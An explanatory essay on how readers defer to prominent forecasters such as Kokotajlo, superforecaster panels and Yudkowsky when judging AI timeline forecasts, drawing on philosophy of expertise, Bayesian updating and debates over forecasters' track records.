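# Deference to prominent figures in judging AI forecasts, and whether people admit to it

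## What it means to defer on an AI forecast

To defer to someone is to move one's belief towards theirs because they hold it, rather than because one has assessed their reasons. People routinely defer to doctors, mechanics and weather services, usually without objection. Deference is more awkward with AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The best-known forecasters disagree by decades, and a reader who compares them can believe that the arguments alone decided their view when a forecaster's familiar name also influenced it.

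Suppose someone in the spring of 2026 wanted to know how soon AI would be able to do most skilled office work, and found two forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gave the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project and was lead author of its widely read scenario *AI 2027*. His median was mid-2028, meaning he thought the actual date was equally likely to be earlier or later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for high measured accuracy on short-term, mostly geopolitical, questions). The median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

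### Different events, and a disagreement underneath

Much of the 22-year gap arises because the two dates are for different events, so both could turn out right. Kokotajlo's date was for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of its own panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

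The 2050 figure is also conditional. The institute asked how likely AGI was before 2100 (the median answer was 80%), then asked for a date assuming it arrives by then. Someone who gave both median answers would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Experts thought AGI 75% likely by 2065 if it comes this century, so that person's overall probability would not pass 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065. Kokotajlo's figure was conditional too, though in April nobody had specified the condition. In August the AI Futures Project admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had not been clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Since then its forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

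The AI Futures forecasts have since moved again. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. This is another distinct milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Lifland's median for it had been about 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists half a dozen more things people may mean by "timelines", from an effect on the physical world to the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

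The forecasts still disagree after accounting for their different definitions, however. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Of their milestones, this is about the closest to the institute's AGI, but someone with the institute's median answers would give AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Timing may explain some of that difference, since the institute closed its survey in May, six months before the evidence that moved the AI Futures authors most. But a reader who has accounted for both definitions and dates still has to decide whom to believe.

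### Three things called deference

A *credence* is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. An *independent impression* is the credence they would hold based on the arguments and evidence alone, ignoring what others believe. Writers on forums also call it an "inside view". An *all-things-considered view* is their credence after taking other people's beliefs into account. If somebody's independent impression of the AGI date is 2045 and their all-things-considered view is 2035, other people's opinions have moved their forecast ten years earlier. Forecasters sometimes use "all-things-considered" more loosely. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead cut his model's 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% and called the result all-things-considered, but he made the cut mostly to account for factors that the model leaves out.

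The word "deference" is even looser. In a discussion of the October 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, one commenter pointed out that people use the word for three different things: adopting another person's credence outright, moving some way towards it, and treating it as evidence about the claim.

These approaches can give quite different results. If the reader's credence is *p* and the expert's is *q*, adopting the expert's credence gives *q*, while moving towards it gives *p* + *w*(*q* − *p*), where *w* is the share of the distance the reader covers. For treating a credence as evidence, a simple rule from the same discussion multiplies the two credences after converting them to odds. The rule is meant for people who have no earlier evidence on the claim. Credences of 60% and 70% are odds of 1.5 and about 2.33, and their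 product is 3.5, or 78%.

| Reader's credence | Expert's credence | Adopting | Moving halfway | Treating as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 70% | 65% | 78% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 95% |

Suppose an expert gives a forecast a 70% chance of being true and a reader gives it 90%. If the reader adopts the expert's figure, their confidence falls by twenty points. If they instead treat the expert's view as further evidence for the forecast and multiply the two odds together, they end up more confident than either person was before. Multiplying is legitimate only if the two estimates rest on separate evidence. If both people formed their view from the same report, this method counts that report twice.

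A reader who adopts an expert's forecast, or moves towards it, is deferring in the ordinary sense. Treating the expert's belief as evidence fits that sense less well, because the reader's credence can end up beyond the expert's figure or further from it than before. In all three cases, though, the reader's credence changes because of what somebody else believes.

Forecasters and their readers do all of these. In the forum post's model of a clear answer, a speaker adopts the timelines of Ajeya Cotra, a well-known AI forecaster, because she seems to have thought about the question most. Kokotajlo gave an unusually open example of moving towards others' views in August, when he was estimating how quickly AI's contribution to programming grows. He measured that contribution as the speed-up AI gives to software engineers at AI companies, minus one. Survey figures from the AI company Anthropic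 suggested that it doubles every 3.6 months, but he settled on 5 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer. In the simple version of his model, the contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. That is 15 months at the faster pace and 21 at the slower, so deference could account for up to six months of the forecast.

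In its April update, the AI Futures Project treated other people's forecasts as evidence. It gave a little weight to the fact that some researchers at AI companies kept predicting automated AI research sooner than it did. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must count slightly toward it happening by then. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) similarly treats shifts in other forecasters' dates as evidence that its author should update now.

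Deferring in any of these ways is different from averaging everyone's opinion. Rice observes in *Epistemic deference*, a short note on the concept, that a deferential person can follow a single authority and ignore the crowd, which is not very modest.

### Where persuasion stops

A reader who changes her mind because she has followed an argument and found it good has changed her independent impression rather than deferred, even if she would never have thought of the argument herself. Commenters under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* rightly insisted that nobody forms an independent impression in isolation. If independence required isolation, all learning from others would count as deference. Rice draws the line at knowing the "full story", which is the reasoning behind one's own position and behind the positions of those who disagree. A person who knew all that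 would already be something of an expert, and knowing who made the argument would give her no further reason to believe it.

Hardly anyone knows the full story about AI timelines, so in practice it is hard to tell deferring to someone from being persuaded by their argument. One commenter under the forum post described how people usually defer without noticing. Someone gives technical reasons why AI is so many years away, and the listener thinks those reasons persuaded her, when they mainly gave her an excuse to trust the speaker. This is *disguised deference*: adopting a conclusion because of who argued for it while believing that the argument was the reason. The same commenter added that any argument has been filtered before it reaches a listener. The speaker may have left out objections, and the listener may have sought out that speaker. Rice quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris,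 who was convinced by arguments but chose whose arguments to hear based on trust. He said that, when choosing which causes to work on, he made friends with people he trusted and "let them convince me".

A forecast's premises make it even harder to distinguish deferring from judging for oneself. For example, Lifland and colleagues name METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as the biggest influence on their November forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI and extrapolate. A patient reader can follow the extrapolation and judge it for herself.

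She cannot do that with the estimate the forecast rests on. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, concluded in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. So a reader who accepts the November forecast after working through it may be persuaded by the inference but deferring on the premise, and she would probably say she found the whole argument convincing.

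In principle, a reader can test how much she deferred by imagining the same text under an unknown name. If her credence would have moved just as far, she was persuaded. Any difference is due to the name. Few people can confidently run this test on themselves.

### Why AI forecasts are hard to judge without deferring

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until decades have passed, but short-range questions sometimes resolve quickly. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The medians for experts, superforecasters and the public all fell between 3 and 4 hours, and METR measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. But a good answer about the next eight months gives little direct evidence about 2050, and how much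 weight past accuracy should get is a separate problem.

Checking a forecast also takes a lot of work. The August forecast combined three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder arrives, with each author choosing his own weights and parameters, and a newcomer would need days to form an opinion of those choices. One commenter on the 2022 post said he knew he could go through prediction sites and dozens of posts, but had no idea where to begin. The post's author guessed that only a small fraction of the people who state a timeline have done enough work to form an independent impression, and that guess prompted a survey.

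Qualified people also disagree, even with the evidence in front of them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts made up roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. In November 2026, days after METR's report, OpenAI published richer data on its own research and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts of short timelines imply. Zvi, who takes the danger very seriously, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027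 at under 50%. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed five kinds of expert in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and concluded that each group had different weaknesses and none could say when AGI will arrive.

Experts disagree so much about AI timelines that choosing which one to trust nearly determines the answer. People can also react against a prominent figure's view. Another commenter under the 2022 post described "anti-deference", in which a community that does not take the AI critic Gary Marcus seriously hears his doubts about present methods and becomes more confident that AGI is near.

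The open questions are how much a name changes people's judgement when the argument stays the same, whether people know this and admit it, and what reduces the name's influence. Direct evidence from AI forecasting is limited to the small 2022 survey and a good deal of argument on forums, so most of the relevant experiments come from other fields.

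## When deferring to an expert is justified

A patient is right to defer to a cardiologist rather than trust her own guess. She knows roughly who the experts are, and most of them would agree with each other. Readers of AI forecasts have neither advantage. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), described their predicament as the problem of the novice and two experts. A novice hears two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. He has no opinions of his own in the field, or none he trusts enough to judge them by, and he cannot become an expert before he has to decide. Goldman asks whether the novice can still be justified in trusting one of them more.

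Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if they can. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence that a novice might still use to choose between two experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence (including their formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman did not write about AI forecasts, for which some of this evidence is much easier to get than the rest.

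### What a reader can learn about AI forecasters

Arguments are the easiest to find, because the AI Futures Project publishes its methods and critics publish replies. But an argument directly justifies a conclusion only for a reader who can tell that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. Readers of the November forecast cannot check METR's estimate for themselves.

Goldman also describes an indirect way for a novice to judge who knows more. If Anna rebuts every piece of evidence Ben offers, and Ben never manages to rebut hers, a novice who cannot judge the rebuttals still has some reason to think that Anna knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much. With AI forecasts, there is often no proper debate to watch. A forecaster who hasn't answered a critic may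 not have read the criticism, and when the forecast is a survey median, there is no single forecaster to reply.

A reader with some technical ability can also check some of an expert's arguments directly. Rice suggests choosing a random subset and examining it more thoroughly than the rest. If one step in five were faulty, a reader who could recognise faults and checked five random steps would find at least one about 67% of the time. The steps have to be random because those a forecaster chooses to explain at length may be the strongest.

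Counting the experts on each side seems simpler, and surveys such as the Forecasting Research Institute's make it easy. Goldman shows why it can mislead. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a claim H. X's belief supports H to the extent that X is likelier to believe it when it is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*. Learning that Y agrees multiplies it by a second ratio:

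P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)

If Y always copies X, Y agrees with probability 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y agrees 80% of the time in both cases, so if X's belief has a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is still 3. But if Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right and only 40% when X is wrong, the combined ratio rises to 6. Y could achieve that by gathering separate evidence, or by listening to X's reasons and trying hard to refute them.

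Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that judging by how many experts hold each view is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. He says the formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. A copier does seem able to add evidence in at least one way. If he is good at choosing whom to copy, and the novice doesn't yet know how reliable the expert he copies is, his choice is evidence about that expert's reliability.

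A reader can count how many experts hold a given view on AI timelines but can rarely tell how independently they reached it. Kokotajlo's admission that he was partly deferring to two colleagues was helpful because such admissions are unusual. The people who study AGI most closely may also have chosen that work because they already expected AGI soon, in which case the majority view among them partly reflects who joined the field.

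Credentials are less useful in AI forecasting than in medicine. A professorship in machine learning shows that someone knows how the systems work, and superforecaster status shows that someone has been accurate over short periods, but neither shows skill at predicting when AGI will arrive. A reader can also consult people who assess the forecasters. 80,000 Hours has done such a review, but it didn't name any of them as the most reliable.

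Experts' interests are often easy to find out and can matter a great deal. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who in 1999 compared published studies of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, an employee who holds shares in a laboratory gains if investors expect powerful systems soon. A charity that works on AI risk may find it easier to raise money if donors think time is short. A researcher who has spent years calling the technology overhyped has a reputation to protect. Goldman would let a novice prefer the expert with less reason to be biased, but that only helps when the difference is clear. It helps even less when a whole field shares a bias, which an outsider will struggle to detect.

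Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can't tell today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such predictions right can infer that she knows something he doesn't, especially if they would be hard to guess. Readers judging an AGI forecaster have to rely on the forecaster's earlier or shorter-range predictions, and people disagree about what these show. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* is one example of such a dispute.

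Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and recommends giving up on solving the problem. For AI forecasts, Goldman's criteria are probably good enough to rule out someone who has an obvious financial motive and no relevant knowledge or published reasoning. They are much less useful for choosing between Kokotajlo and a panel of superforecasters.

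### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

A reader who can follow the arguments may not need to choose an expert at all. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, claimed that once someone fully knows the argument for a claim, learning who made it should barely change their credence. In symbols, with H as the claim:

P(H | argument, authority) = P(H | argument)

He explains this with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night shouldn't change their estimate, because night only affects whether the sprinkler is running.

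If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts see that evidence and come to believe the claim. So a reader who hears that an expert believes a claim can infer that there is probably good evidence for it. If she then sees all the evidence and can judge it, she no longer needs that inference. But if she knows only that a famous geologist believes something about rocks, she can still learn a lot from his reasons.

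The equation holds exactly only if the reader understands every step and knows everything that bears on the expert's view. Yudkowsky accepts that in practice nobody can completely stop relying on authority. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, so her still making the argument suggests that no serious counterevidence exists. Judging a step may also require intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He says people should give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than to the same statement from himself.

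An author's expertise can justify a substantial difference in credence when the reader can assess only part of the case. Suppose she reads an argument and would give its conclusion 80% if the author had missed no serious objection, but 30% if he had. She thinks a leading researcher would miss one 10% of the time and an unknown blogger 40% of the time. Her credence should be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% if the researcher wrote the argument, and 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% if the blogger did. If her estimates of how often each would miss an objection are sound, she is right to give the conclusion 15 points more credence when the researcher wrote the same text. So someone who would have changed her credence less if an unknown person had written the same text has deferred, but hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

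In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that experts rarely present full technical arguments to an audience able to follow them, and that the published arguments are often a small fraction of what convinced their author. Another commenter agreed but said people tend to give authority too much weight even when they can partly evaluate the arguments. A much later commenter thought too little deference had become the bigger problem. He wrote that popular cranks explain themselves better than most experts, and that their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical case. The same reader could make both mistakes, deferring too much to a famous forecaster and trusting her own judgment too much against an obscure one.

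Yudkowsky named global warming as a subject where his advice should not apply. So many observations bear on it, he commented, that anyone who tries to check them personally will do even worse than someone trying to decide which authority to trust. AI timelines are more like global warming than like a proof in probability theory. A reader may be able to check one extrapolation so well that its author no longer matters, but to ignore authority on the date of AGI, she would also need to know about chip supply, research productivity, measurement problems and much else.

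### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

According to the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, a reader who trusts someone more than herself should set her own reasons aside. The fact that an authority believes something is, in Zagzebski's words, a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than adding to them, which is known as *preemption*. The reader remembers her own reasons but stops weighing them, much as a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without considering that he is in a hurry.

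Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects preemption. She thinks people should treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is strong evidence to weigh with everything else, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides. Philosophers call this the *total evidence* view. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, also criticises preemption, though he accepts that it may be appropriate in some circumstances.

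The main argument for preemption comes from Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you on some type of question, and you decide each case yourself before adding some extra weight to her answer. You will be wrong as often as she is when you end up agreeing with her, but at your own, higher rate when you still overrule her. Raz concludes that you will match her accuracy only if you never overrule her.

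Zagzebski supports this with experiments on rats and people. When a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right on only 62.5% of trials if their guesses don't track the actual sequence. They would do better to choose the more reliable option every time.

Lackey's strongest objection concerns outrageous claims. If a trusted pastor says that women are morally inferior to men, and his word replaces all the reasons a member of his church has to think otherwise, she should apparently believe him. Zagzebski replies that if a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient trusts the doctor's judgement less than her own belief that this is too many, so she should stop treating the doctor as an authority. To Lackey, this looks like weighing the doctor's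 testimony, because the patient can recognise the prescription as outrageous only by using other evidence, which she was supposed to have set aside.

Jäger describes a more careful defense of preemption, proposed by Thomas Grundmann, that lets laypeople test an authority using reasons from outside the field. They can notice that other authorities disagree, that the argument contains a logical mistake, or that it implies something false in another discipline. For example, a reader of AI forecasts could reject a model that required more electricity than the world can generate. But Jäger points out that sometimes no outside check exists, which leaves a follower of a bad authority with nothing to correct her.

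Jäger also worries that experts may not have considered the layperson's reasons. Grundmann and Jan Constantin answer this worry for cases where the layperson's method is at least as good as the expert's. They argue that if an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, someone who looks up on a clear night and sees nothing can rely on her own eyes, because the question no longer belongs to the astronomer's domain. Jäger replies that the astronomer would then also lose her authority on the question if the layperson did see the comet, which is odd, since the prediction would have come true.

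The total evidence view has an equally serious problem. People who weigh an expert's word against their own reasons will sometimes let bad reasons outweigh it, because they do the weighing with the same unreliable judgement. Lackey gives the example of someone who knows he is poor at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If he treats her opinion as one consideration among many, he will probably do worse than if he just believed her. Defenders of preemption add that he may count reasons twice if the expert has already considered them, though Jäger answers that an expert's endorsement of a reason can be new evidence.

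Lackey replies to the problem of bad reasons by arguing that a layperson can match an expert's accuracy without setting his own reasons aside. If he gave the expert's word so much weight that it always outweighed his own reasons, he would be right exactly as often as someone who had set them aside. He could do even better by following the expert except when he knows she is wrong. Raz overlooks this because he assigns the layperson a single error rate for every case where he overrules the authority. Someone who is usually less accurate than the expert may be more accurate on the few questions where he has unusually good evidence.

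This reply seems right in principle, but it relies on people recognising those few questions, and an overconfident reader will think far too many questions qualify. Preemption is a cruder rule, but it protects her from that mistake. The dispute continues. Lackey argued in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that neither always adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor always replacing one's own with the authority's works as a general policy. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a version of the authority view against Lackey and argues that her adviser view lacks the authority view's advantages.

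For AI timelines, the total evidence view is more useful than preemption, mostly because the authorities disagree. Lackey points out that if two authorities contradict each other and each opinion replaces all of a reader's other reasons, she has no reasons left for choosing between them. Preemption is more plausible for individual premises. A reader with no information of her own about how fast Anthropic improves its models has nothing to weigh against METR's estimate, so it hardly matters whether she adds the estimate to her reasons or lets it replace them.

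Someone who defers to an expert also needs to know why he believes what he does. If she had simply adopted Lifland's earlier median of about 2030, she could follow his change to 2027 in November, but she couldn't tell whether the new evidence justified it. If she later lost confidence in him, she would have to form a new forecast from scratch.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) turns the total evidence view into conditions for when people should trust the output of AI systems, and these conditions apply to human forecasters with little change. A person should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the source's validated domain, if the source shows evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if she has independent reasons that the source plausibly hasn't considered. Otherwise she should defer. On the date of AGI, no forecaster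 has a validated domain that extends to 2050, and comparably qualified people disagree. By Lange's standard, a reader should therefore hesitate to defer to any single forecaster, though she can still count each one's view as evidence.

### What an expert's credence is worth

A reader who treats an expert's credence as evidence still has to decide how far to update on it. Say an expert gave odds of 1:6 (about 14%) to a claim H, such as "AGI will arrive by 2040", then saw new evidence and moved to 1:2 (about 33%). Bayes' rule says that new odds equal old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, so the expert's evidence had a likelihood ratio of (1/2) ÷ (1/6) = 3. This means the expert was three times as likely to see it if H is true as if H is false.

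A reader who starts at 2:1 (67%) and hasn't seen that evidence should multiply his odds by 3, which gives 6:1 (86%). If he instead averaged his 67% with the expert's 33%, he would fall to 50% and become less confident in H after learning about evidence for it.

This only works if the reader knows the expert's starting odds. In the table below, the expert always ends at 1:2 and the reader always starts at 2:1.

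| Expert's starting odds | Likelihood ratio of her evidence | Reader's new odds | Reader's new credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:6 | 3 | 6:1 | 86% |
| 1:2 | 1 | 2:1 | 67% |
| 1:1 | 1/2 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 2:1 | 1/4 | 1:2 | 33% |

The expert states 33% in every case, but the reader should end up anywhere from 33% to 86%, depending on the expert's starting odds. Averaging their credences gives the right answer here only if the expert began at even odds. The same is true of the forum commenter's rule of multiplying their odds, which treats the expert's whole credence as if it came from evidence. If the expert began at 2:1, as the reader did, the reader should adopt her view.

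The calculation also assumes that, given whether H is true, the expert's evidence is independent of whatever put the reader at 2:1. If he already had all her evidence, he shouldn't move at all. He must also trust that she judged the evidence correctly, and her starting odds must not reflect information he lacks. If she began at 1:6 because she knew of a serious obstacle to AGI, he needs to account for that obstacle as well as the later good news.

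Readers of AI forecasts can sometimes meet these conditions. If a forecaster regularly publishes her probability that the same event will happen by the same date, readers can see how much her estimate has changed. A sceptic who becomes less sceptical may have seen strong evidence, even if her probability is still low. But when the change follows a public report that everyone in the field has read, a reader who has also read it should treat very little of the change as new evidence.

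### Choosing whom to defer to

A reader advised to "defer to the experts" on AI timelines first has to choose which experts. She could take the combined forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus, Yudkowsky's view, or the view of a typical machine learning professor who has thought about timelines for twenty minutes. These can give very different answers.

Each choice also commits her to a view about what makes a forecaster reliable. If she picks superforecasters, she has decided that calibration and measured accuracy matter most, even on a question unlike those they were tested on. If she picks the heads of AI companies, she has decided that their inside information outweighs any bias from their interests. If she picks the regular writers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk at length, she is trusting how that community reasons. She could ask another expert which group to believe,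 but she would have to choose that expert too. Even to pick a forecaster at random, she would first have to decide which forecasters to include.

A reader who intends to defer still benefits from learning something about the subject. She is unlikely to forecast better than people who have worked on the question for years, but she may learn enough to check some of their claims and see which of their disagreements matter.

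## Track records as a reason to defer

Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence of expertise, but most AI forecasters have made few predictions precise enough to grade. People have still argued at length over whether Eliezer Yudkowsky's old predictions should lower confidence in his current ones, and whether superforecasters deserve any deference on AI.

### The case against special weight for Yudkowsky

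Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and popularise the idea that AI might destroy humanity. In 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated this outcome as practically certain and frightened a lot of people. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought they were reacting mainly to who had written it. The essay contained no substantial new arguments, and he could not imagine a similar one by somebody else having nearly as much effect.

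Garfinkel responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which argues that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage.

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the months before the essay, so its readers weren't relying on deference alone. Another answered that few readers had likely read it all. People might also read arguments on both sides and still accept Yudkowsky's weighing of them because of his status, confidence or emotive style. This would be disguised deference, but neither commenter had data on how common it was.

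Garfinkel's oldest example is from 1999, when Yudkowsky, then about twenty, guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive no later than 2010. He expected it to cause human extinction by default. As Garfinkel understands it, the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded largely in the hope of building a superintelligence first. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute was also sponsoring a programming language called Flare, which, according to its documentation, would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

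The next example is a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky described a small team that finds a few deep insights, works in a basement for a while and writes a program smart enough to reprogram itself, which then rapidly becomes far more intelligent. Hanson thought this scenario underrated computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data. When Hanson raised the possibility of the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said that didn't sound right, except perhaps for the final stretch after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before nanotechnology. Garfinkel considered the prediction extreme even after halving the number of orders of magnitude and allowing for a delay.

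Garfinkel also found Yudkowsky's reasons weak. One was that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, which suggests that a mind doesn't need an enormous program. Garfinkel answered that even if a short program is enough, computing power could still be the main bottleneck. AI progress since the debate has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, and he counted that in Hanson's favour. But Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel called a clear dead end.

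This example is weaker than the two failed date predictions because the question is still partly open. Frontier models need vast data centres, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest, but METR now attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself, which is at least similar to a slower version of what Yudkowsky described. One commenter under Garfinkel's post still expected a sudden jump and thought Yudkowsky had been approximately right.

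Garfinkel's remaining examples depend on how good one thinks certain arguments were. He says Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the case for it still had important gaps. He also says Yudkowsky later relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to infer how advanced AI will behave. A reader who could settle those disputes would need a track record much less.

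### What a list of failures can prove

Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that, some years before writing the post, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and had come away thinking that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. When he wrote the post, he used the examples that immediately came to mind. He then realised he couldn't show they were representative, and decided to say so rather than spend the time on a proper count.

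A list of failed predictions doesn't show how often a forecaster was right. If a forecaster makes forty bold predictions and thirty come true, a critic can still fill an essay with the other ten, and someone who reads only the essay can't work out that the forecaster was right 75% of the time. But a few clear failures can refute the claim that someone hardly ever fails. Garfinkel wrote partly because he kept hearing that Yudkowsky had an exceptionally good record, and had even encountered the view that he was virtually the only person able to think clearly about AI alignment. Two missed dates are good evidence against such claims, but much weaker evidence for giving Yudkowsky the same weight as any other serious researcher.

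Garfinkel more or less accepted this. He wrote afterwards that he hadn't explored how to weigh the misses against Yudkowsky's early insights and long study of the subject, and that he should have either defended the post's main claim properly or presented the post as some evidence about reliability. After commenters offered a more favourable reading of coherence arguments, he also said he might drop that example.

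Another difficulty is that the clearest failures are old. One commenter compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad high-school essay and pointed out that Yudkowsky's website disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. The 2001 forecast was also presented as only a guess that depended heavily on funding. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because, although teenagers often hold silly opinions, few conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it. He also thought the old prediction closely resembled the present one. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson, thinking better of someone who acts on an unusual belief than of someone who holds it and does nothing.

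A prediction stays on a forecaster's record even if they disown it, but learning from it should count somewhat in their favor. Garfinkel looked for a passage where Yudkowsky explained what his nanotechnology mistake had taught him about forecasting AI, but didn't find one. A commenter pointed to a later dialogue in which Yudkowsky quotes his 1999 forecasts and says that almost nobody then attached probability distributions to such things. This is a partial answer at best, because it explains why he gave a date without qualification but not why he expected catastrophe so soon.

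Garfinkel argued more convincingly that originality is different from accuracy. The first person to take a theory seriously may be attached to it, or may have believed it before the evidence justified it. He also thought Yudkowsky's large and probably good influence on the world was no extra reason to believe him. If Yudkowsky had never published anything and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into people's heads, his forecasts would be just as credible. A commenter replied that choosing to publish was evidence of good judgement about what matters. That seems right, but judging which problems deserve attention is different from judging how likely they are to kill us.

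### Deferring to a worldview

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who wrote the main reply to Garfinkel, agreed that people relied too much on Yudkowsky and that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought Garfinkel's conclusion was badly wrong. He argued that in a new field, the people with spotless records are mostly those who never made a big claim, so anyone who does make big claims should be expected to have a mixed record. Ngo would defer more to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's, but would give less weight to his probabilities.

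He added that some forecasters state their independent impression and others state their all-things-considered view. Suppose two people both reach 90% on the arguments, but one of them consults colleagues and announces 60%. If the event doesn't happen, the squared errors are 0.81 and 0.36, so the person who moved towards her colleagues' view looks much better calibrated. Anyone who then defers to her is partly deferring to those colleagues. This is a fair warning about comparing records, but it would excuse Yudkowsky only if his more extreme numbers were independent impressions, and the commenters couldn't agree on what his all-things-considered number was.

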